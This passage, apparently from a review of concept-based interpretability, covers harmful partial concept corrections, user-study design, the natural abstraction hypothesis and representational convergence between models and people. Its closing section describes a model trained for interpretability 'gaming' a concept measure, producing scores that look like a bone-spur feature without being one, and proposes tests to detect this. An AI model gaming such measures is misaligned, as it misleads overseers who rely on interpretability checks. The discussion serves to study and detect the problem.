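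Studies of other kinds of explanation also have mixed results. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports 10% higher accuracy with the system, but the comparison had only eight clinicians and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.619). Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. Showing them high confidence scores from the AI increased their trust but made them rely on the AI too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate.

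### When a true correction makes the answer worse

A person can correct a concept accurately and still get a worse answer from the model. Suppose the blackbird classifier from earlier is given a photograph of an unusually large blackbird, far away, with its beak in shadow. The model gives "black feathers" 0.9, "yellow beak" 0.2 and "large body" 0.1. The last two scores are too low, since both concepts are present. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gives to "blackbird".

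| Concepts corrected | Blackbird total | Crow total | Probability of blackbird | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.7 | 65% | 0.44 |
| Large body | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5% | 3.05 |
| Large body and yellow beak | 1.9 | 0.9 | 73% | 0.31 |
| Yellow beak only | 3.7 | −0.9 | 99% | 0.01 |

The two mistakes had cancelled out. Correcting only the body leaves the beak mistake unopposed, and the answer changes to "crow".

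Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

R_S is the average loss over the test data after the correction, and R_∅ is the average loss before it. If R_S is greater than R_∅, the correction does harm on average. One cause is that a partial correction can produce a combination of concepts that was absent from the final classifier's training data.

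When a model has unnamed units alongside its named concepts, correcting every concept can make its answer worse. Suppose the correct answer is C + 3U, where C is a named concept and U is one missing from the list. An unnamed unit encodes only whether U differs from the model's prediction of C. If C and U are both 1 but the model predicts C = 0, the unit encodes "different", so the classifier computes U = 1 and outputs 3 instead of 4. When a person corrects C to 1, the unit still encodes "different", so the classifier computes U = 0 and outputs 1. The correction raises the squared error from 1 to 9.

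Verghese and colleagues use this construction to prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee safe corrections. In it, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes if concept errors are rare enough, but corrections can still do arbitrarily large harm. Espinosa Zarlenga, who proposed the conditions, is a co-author.

In a test on artificial data, 84% of the possible orders in which concepts could be corrected passed through a harmful state when training included no protection against harm. A second test used bird classifiers trained on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts, with 512 random orders for each set. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, which trains the model on fully corrected concepts, 91.2% of these orders passed through a harmful state.

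That percentage sounds worse than it is, because it counts any rise in average loss above 0.00000001. The largest rise for each model averaged 0.0054, enough to lower a typical 70% probability for the right species to about 69.6%. But the loss on individual images can rise much more than the average, as in the blackbird example.

To reduce the harm, Verghese and colleagues add a penalty whenever one more true correction raises the loss:

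L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

In the blackbird example, correcting the body first would incur a penalty of 2.61, and then correcting the beak would incur none. With this penalty, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4% and the largest average rise fell to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, question whether less harm means better corrections. A model that barely responds to corrections does little harm, but it also does little good. They therefore split the effect of corrections:

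loss after = loss before + harm − useful gain

Suppose two models start with a loss of 0.50. Corrections to the first cause harm of 0.10 and a gain of 0.30, which leaves a loss of 0.30. Corrections to the second cause less harm (0.04) but also a smaller gain (0.12), which leaves a higher loss of 0.42.

They found this pattern when they simulated corrections to six features that radiologists describe in breast ultrasounds. Training against the worst possible correction reduced harm compared with training on the average one, but lost more of the useful gain in all 21 comparisons. On CUB, they confirmed that L_mono reduces harm. It also raised the loss for all 80 concept sets, and almost all of the increase was present before any correction, so part of the apparent improvement comes from a worse starting point.

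### What a convincing user study needs

A study of whether concepts help people should compare people working alone, people who see only the model's answer, people who also see its concepts, and people who can change those concepts. Without the second group, any benefit might come from the answer rather than the concepts. The study should also measure the model's accuracy on its own, because if a person using the model does worse than the model alone, adding the person hasn't helped. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, on diabetic eye disease, includes the first three conditions, but with highlighted image regions in place of concepts. It had only six readers, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

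A control with uninformative explanations is also useful. In an older test of feature recognition, people saw example images and chose which of two new images would activate the feature. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The ranking of the two models reversed when their scores were measured against these baselines. A study of concept bottlenecks could similarly include a control group that sees shuffled concept scores.

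A test must include cases where the model is wrong and report those results separately, because otherwise a person who always agrees with the model looks like a good decision-maker. It should also include cases where the model's answer is right but its concepts are wrong, because the wrong concepts might lead people to reject good advice. Bogani and colleagues drew the model's mistakes from only six emails and four bird photographs, so their results on mistakes may depend heavily on those items.

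People should see the conditions in random order or be randomly assigned to separate groups, and the main analysis should include those who ignore the controls. Exclusions can also affect the comparison. In the bird study, 196 people failed an attention check, 130 of them in the unaided group. The researchers then assigned later participants to the groups that needed more people, but the results were the same for the first 400, who were all assigned at random.

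Sample size is a harder problem in medicine. Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 people per group to detect a small effect reliably, far more than the eight or twelve specialists in some clinical studies. Having each doctor judge many cases under every condition would help, provided the cases are new each time.

Studies should mainly measure the accuracy of the final decision, and also record the time taken. Trust and agreement with the model are poor substitutes. In *Clarity* (2026), participants used only the displayed concepts to judge whether a model was right. This tests whether concepts expose mistakes, but not whether they help someone who can also see the image make better decisions. If people can make corrections, researchers should also record the model's answer before and after each one, and count both the answers that improved and those that got worse.

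## Whether models arrive at human concepts on their own

If models learned human concepts unaided, choosing concepts, labelling images and testing the results would take much less work. Researchers have measured to what extent models do this, but much of the debate starts from a theory of why they would.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this theory the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary of one part of the world that drops most of the detail but keeps what matters for predicting things far away from it. Suppose a gear with 20 teeth drives a gear with 40. Each contains a vast number of moving atoms, but anyone who knows that the first gear has turned by 90° can tell that the second has turned by 45°. Knowing more about the atoms wouldn't help. In symbols, f(Y) is a complete summary of Y for predicting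 X if

P(X | Y) = P(X | f(Y))

Here Y is the full state of the first gear, f(Y) is its angle and X is the angle of the second gear.

The hypothesis makes three claims.

- *The world allows compact summaries.* For most physical systems, a few numbers carry nearly everything that matters at a distance.
- *Human concepts are such summaries.* "Tree" and "gear" are useful words because they pick out information of this kind.
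- *Different learners converge.* People, animals and machines with very different designs end up with roughly the same summaries.

People who accept the claim about convergence can still disagree about how much it implies. There might be a single natural set of concepts that every capable learner uses, in which case any capable x-ray model would have a feature for bone spurs. Or there might be a limited stock of useful concepts, of which each learner acquires only some, and a developer would have to check whether a particular model had learned the one for bone spurs.

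In his own version, Wentworth also claims that the natural concepts are separate, with no continuous range of alternatives between them. A learner could describe a gear by its speed ω and temperature T, or by blends such as ω²T and ω³T. Wentworth expects learners to use speed and temperature. The numbers in the "mixed" column of the ladybird table are similar blends.

### Whether the world allows compact summaries

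The success of science is the main evidence for this claim. Countless things could affect how fast a sled slides down a hill, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets nearly the same speed every time. Chaos helps explain why. When balls bounce around in a box, their collisions magnify any small uncertainty about their positions until only a few facts still help with prediction, such as the total energy and the number of balls.

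Few laws in the social sciences are this compact. Even in physics, an extra number usually helps a little, as measuring air currents does for a box of gas, so there may be no obvious point at which to stop adding them. The mathematical results behind the hypothesis don't settle this either. They mostly describe systems with infinitely many parts, and they don't specify how a learner would encode its summaries. Wentworth accepts both criticisms.

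### Whether human concepts are those summaries

People learn new words quickly, which suggests that they choose among few possible meanings. For example, there are 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) black-and-white images of 6 × 6 pixels, and a category can include or exclude each one. Each new labelled image rules out half of the remaining categories, so a learner with no expectations would need to see all 69 billion images. A learner who expected one of 1,000 categories could manage with about ten well-chosen examples. People often need only a few, so they must share a fairly small stock of candidate meanings. But they also share a type of brain, so the stock could come from either the world or the brain.

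The usual objection is that concepts differ between cultures. Traditional Polynesian navigators follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its direction against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although sometimes it did not exist. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Both groups have human brains and sail on the same kind of sea, so it is hard to argue that there is only one natural way to think about navigation.

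The objection is weaker against the idea of a limited stock of concepts. There may be only a few workable ways to navigate at sea, with a culture's tools and training determining which one it adopts. Some differences also come only from experience. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would acquire one soon after seeing it.

It is harder to argue that a model would arrive at a concept such as justice on its own, because justice probably depends on human social instincts and history as well as on the outside world. The dimensions that researchers derive from people's odd-one-out choices include concepts of both kinds. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 of these dimensions. Many describe the objects themselves, such as "metallic or artificial", "animal-related" and "tubular". Others depend on what people do with an object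 or associate with it, such as "valuable or precious", "sports-related or playing-related" and "feminine (stereotypical)". A model might find "tubular" without help, but it could learn the feminine stereotype only from people.

### Whether different learners should converge

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share concepts only when they already have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and one with unlimited memory can store every case separately without forming any concepts.

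The post illustrates the effect of goals with a game in which a player moves a cursor on a 6 × 6 grid and switches pixels between black and white. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores for a white outer rim and a black inner square. If both have to play with short programs, the first will probably form the concept "top half" and the second "outer rim", even though they see the same grid. According to the post, adding enough conditions to the hypothesis reduces it almost to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

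In his reply to the post, Wentworth accepts only that the learners' surroundings must be similar. He argues that different senses matter less as learners become more capable. People can't see radio waves, for example, but they came to need the concept anyway. He says different goals and constraints shouldn't matter. If learners that differed in these ways failed to converge, that would be a standard way to refute the hypothesis. He adds the condition that the learners' tasks must reward general abilities and the learners must acquire them. Less capable learners may use only some of the natural concepts.

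The proviso excludes the pixel game, which rewards no general ability, but it also excludes most of the models that developers want to interpret. For example, a network that only grades knee X-rays could lack a radiologist's concepts even if the hypothesis were true.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has sketched how the ease of understanding models might change as they become more capable. In his sketch, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones have confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. Concepts become clear near human level and may become alien beyond it. On this view, reliance on texture and neurons that respond to both cats and cars are signs that a model is not yet capable enough to form the right concepts. That is possible, but almost any single result could fit the sketch, so testing it requires measurements across many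 models.

### Vision models and people

Early evidence that models converge on human concepts came from CLIP. One of its neurons responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Like a person's concept, the neuron responds to the same subject across very different kinds of image. But CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its training favoured grouping pictures the way people describe them.

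*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* compared people and a network more systematically. The researchers had VGG-16, an image classifier trained without captions, make 20 million odd-one-out choices about pictures of the same 1,854 kinds of object that people had judged. Separately for people and the network, they then described each object by the short list of numbers, none negative and most zero, that best predicted the choices. They needed 68 of these numbers, or dimensions, for people and 70 for the network.

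Most human dimensions were semantic, such as "food-related". The network's dimensions were more often visual, such as "round", or a mixture of visual and semantic. The overall patterns of similarity in humans and the network correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80.

Even the well-matched dimensions differed in detail between the network and people. The network's "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. The researchers had highlighted the image regions that drove each dimension and generated new pictures to maximise it, and both of these standard checks seemed to confirm the dimensions' names. They found the difference only when they compared the network with people image by image.

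People and the network could also make the same choice for different reasons, as in this invented example with one number for "animal" and one for "white".

| Object | People (animal, white) | Network (animal, white) |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| White rabbit | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Fire engine | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Brown bear | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| White fridge | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) |

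For polar bear, rabbit and fire engine, the dot products make the fire engine the odd one out in both columns. For polar bear, brown bear and fridge, people leave out the fridge, but the network leaves out the brown bear. The researchers looked for such differences by deleting one dimension at a time and measuring how much each choice changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for the network's.

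CLIP was also more visual than people, but less so than VGG-16. Training on captions therefore seems to bring a model's concepts closer to human ones without making them the same.

### Which dimensions models share with one another

A feature that appears in many separately trained models is less likely to be an accident of one of them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for such features in 162 models. For each model, they computed a table S of the similarities between 22,248 photographs, then looked for a table W with 50 non-negative numbers per photograph such that

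W Wᵀ ≈ S

Each column of W is one dimension. To see whether a dimension recurs across models, the researchers matched the columns of every pair of models and squared the cosine similarity of each match. For example, if one model's dimension has the values 2, 2 and 0 for a frog, a ladybird and a tractor, and the matching dimension in another model has 2, 1 and 0, the squared similarity is 36 / (8 × 5) = 0.9. A dimension's universality score is the average of its squared similarities over all the other models, corrected for chance.

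Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while agreement between two runs on the same model was typically 0.84. Even the most widely shared dimensions therefore recur only partly.

People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the dimensions least shared across models, compared with 4% of the most shared. 80% of the most shared dimensions had a semantic theme, whether or not the photographs also looked alike. Features that recur across models are therefore the most likely to be nameable.

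The shared dimensions also predicted human choices better. The more universal half of each model's dimensions matched people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Both halves fell far below the noise ceiling of about 67%, so what models share is still a poor match for what people share. Dimensions that few models share contribute about as much to a model's similarities as the universal ones, so naming only the shared dimensions would leave much of the model unexplained.

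The study also found that goals and surroundings both affected how universal a model's dimensions were, as *Abstractions are not Natural* predicts. Neither size nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted universality, and differences in architecture had no significant effect. But 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different and rather narrow task, all had low scores. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and one trained to remove noise scored lowest. A network trained only on faces scored about half as high as networks trained on varied objects. Wentworth's proviso could exclude the narrowly trained networks, since a task like removing noise hardly requires general ability.

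Two features of the test favour human concepts. The photographs show 1,854 kinds of object with everyday names, so a dimension that sorts them by kind will look semantic. People also built the models for tasks they care about, as Mahner and colleagues acknowledge.

### Language models and people

Language models learn from what people write, so some agreement with people is almost inevitable. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes the largest comparison, by Du and colleagues (2025). It used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on the 1,854 objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Du and colleagues derived 66 dimensions for each of the three. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related", and they aligned closely with the human dimensions and with activity in parts of the brain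 that respond to faces and places.

The dimensions are this tidy partly because the method allows only sparse, non-negative ones, which tend to be easier to name. A short list of meaningful dimensions can predict a model's answers, but this result does not show that the model computes its answers from such a list.

To find out what makes language models more human-like, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open-weight models on 128 objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned the answers into a map of the objects, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the map from people's choices as closely as possible. Their measure is

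R² = 1 − (squared distances left over) / (total squared distances in the human map)

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a high score. Larger models scored higher on average (a correlation of 0.45), but size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other differences. Training on images as well as text didn't raise scores and may have lowered them, although the study included few such models.

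Instruction tuning uses examples and preferences that usually come from people, so its effect isn't clear evidence that models form concepts on their own. It may also have improved the models' answers more than their concepts. A model without this training often answers direct questions poorly, and a map built from poor answers would be distorted even if the model represented the objects well.

Two results in the study weaken the link between a model's capability and how closely its concepts match human ones. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that do much worse on general benchmarks. FastText, a set of word vectors far smaller than any of the language models, scored notably high. Much of how people relate objects to each other can apparently be learned from which words occur together, because people's writing already reflects it.

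The concepts of early language models varied from task to task, whereas people's stay fairly stable. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared people and models on 30 items, using similarity questions and lists of each item's properties. A map based on people's 3,600 similarity judgements predicted 75% of held-out judgements, about as often as people agreed with one another. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that human concepts are consistent across cultures, whereas those of language models vary with the task. If a model's similarity judgements depend on how the question is asked, agreement with people on a single task is weak evidence about its concepts in general. The models in the original study are several generations old, so the result needs repeating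 with newer ones.

Language models may also lack what people learn by looking. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) extracted concept representations from LLaMA3-70B, which learned from text alone, and found that they diverged from human judgements on visually grounded dimensions. This fits the argument that learners need similar senses. But adding images did not help the models in Studdiford and colleagues' study, which suggests that sight is not the only thing missing.

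### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related claim about models alone in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They report that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between things in their representations become more similar from model to model. They propose that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

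Researchers test this by giving photographs to a vision model and the matching texts to a language model. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares which items each model places close together. For a photograph of a frog, it takes the ten other photographs that the vision model places closest to it, and the ten texts that the language model places closest to the frog photograph's text. If three of those photographs are paired with three of those texts, the score for the frog is 0.3. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

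*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two properties of large models can inflate these scores. The first is width, the number of values in a representation. CKA between two unrelated models is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items compared. In the original test, some models had a width eight times the number of items. The mutual-neighbour score expected by chance doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, or about 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,024 items.

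The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the texts, so that the frog's photograph might be paired with a text about trams, and repeat the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best layers. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

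max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score. Suppose a small pair of models has s = 0.30 and τ = 0.20, and a large pair has s = 0.60 and τ = 0.55. The original score doubles from the small pair to the large one, but the corrected score falls slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11.

The table shows how strongly each measure rose with the language model's ability, as a correlation over 204 pairs of vision and language models.

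| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Who is near whom | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The researchers conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours but not on a common overall arrangement, a view they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. With correlations of 0.45 and 0.39, some overall convergence may remain, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it looked.

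*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. It starts from the relations that two models share, then also requires the related items to be about equally similar in both models. When this requirement was loose, larger vision models generally aligned better. When the cosine similarities had to match to within about 0.01, only about 5% of the agreement remained.

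### Why agreement between models may not be agreement with people

Shared neighbours can still be informative. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched a vision model's classes to a language model's words without any paired examples. If cats are close to dogs and far from lorries in both models, that pattern alone helps identify which group of pictures goes with the word "cat". On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

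Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. The structure might come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. People also choose what to photograph and what to mention in text. The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* likewise describes current models as converging on the statistics of the world at a human scale, as human instruments and theories present it.

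If a developer wants a model to have human concepts, it may not matter whether the model's concepts match ours because both reflect reality or because the model learned from human data, as long as it will be used on similar data. The reason matters more if the model is meant to study galaxies or proteins, where people have fewer everyday concepts for it to learn.

Even if the hypothesis about neighbours or the one about distances were true, it wouldn't guarantee a nameable feature. Any measure based on cosines would show perfect agreement between the original and mixed columns of the ladybird table, although only the original has a number for "animal". In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to *translate* one representation into another from *concept consistency*, in which the individual concepts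 match one to one. The two ladybird columns translate into each other perfectly, but their individual numbers don't match.

In theory, either property should produce the other under certain assumptions. In tests with sparse autoencoders, training for one didn't reliably produce the other. Dhimoila and colleagues also tested their alignment score with people. Participants saw the images that most activate a feature in one model, then chose which of two sets of images came from the matching feature in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for features from autoencoders trained without any alignment. Such checks test the natural abstraction hypothesis more directly than overall similarity scores do, because the hypothesis is about individual concepts.

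### When training for meaning is a nudge and when it invites gaming

How far models converge on human concepts affects what happens when developers train them to be interpretable. For example, a developer might penalise an x-ray model whenever its "bone spur" score disagrees with a radiologist's label. If models converge strongly, an accurate model needs something like the concept of a bone spur anyway. The penalty then only has to make the score reflect that concept, with little loss of accuracy.

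If models converge only weakly on human concepts, the most useful feature for the model may be a blend of texture, bone density and other things no radiologist would name. Training then rewards the model for keeping this blend while producing scores that satisfy the measure. The result may look like a bone-spur feature on the test images without being one. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when people make a measure a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Training harder to satisfy the measure could make the problem worse, because it also rewards exploiting the measure's gaps.

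On very demanding tasks, the best features might become less like human concepts as models improve, but people might still be able to understand them. Someone from 200 years ago would have found quantum mechanics bizarre but could have learned it from a good teacher, much as chess grandmasters learned unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero. In such cases, it would be better to teach people the model's concepts than to make the model use familiar ones.

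The evidence on whether models arrive at human concepts on their own is mixed. For two caption-trained models in the AligNet study, a single linear layer brought broad similarities about as close to people's as full retraining did, which suggests that these models needed only a small adjustment. Mahner and colleagues also found that training on human similarity judgements made the dimensions of eight out of nine models more universal, as expected if people and models were converging on the same concepts. However, the bird classifiers that scored a wing by looking at the head satisfied their labels without learning the concept. Those labels described the species rather than the photograph, so this result is as much evidence of a problem with the labels as of a failure to converge. The outcome may well differ between concepts, even within a single model.

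Several observations would help to tell a nudge from gaming for a particular concept.

| Observation | If the model converges on the concept | If it games the measure |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on a few labels, before any concept training | Also works on unfamiliar kinds of image | Works only on images like the labelled ones |
| Cost in accuracy as models improve, with leakage blocked | Shrinks | Stays the same or grows |
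| Interpretability tests that played no part in training | Improve along with the trained measure | Improve little or not at all |
| Further training without the concept penalty | The feature survives | The feature drifts away from its name |
| Models with other designs, data and goals | Develop a matching feature | Satisfy the measure in different ways |

Bottleneck models can be accurate even when their concepts are meaningless. A small drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that a model would learn human concepts on its own only if the bottleneck lets no extra information through. The small, constant drop that Guide Labs reports for Steerling-8B is not enough to show that the model would learn its concepts without being trained to.

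The most practical option is to use tests that played no part in training. A developer could train a model on concept labels, then test it in two ways, by blurring the relevant part of each image and by asking people to predict where the feature will be active. A model that had only learned to satisfy the labels would not be expected to do well on either test. Developers will need new tests once they start using these to select models.

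Removing the penalty and continuing to train would show whether the task itself sustains the feature. The developer should run the same test on an arbitrary feature, such as one trained on random labels, because networks can also keep features that neither help nor hurt performance on the task.

Comparing models would provide the most evidence about the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, but only if the models had less in common than those in most current studies. Nearly all of those models learn from photographs that people took or text that people wrote. A stricter test would use capable, general models that learned from unselected recordings, such as those from fixed cameras or scientific instruments, without captions or human categories. If these models still developed separate features for animals and plants, human data couldn't explain them. If they divided the same scenes in ways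 that people could neither name nor learn, that would count heavily against the hypothesis.
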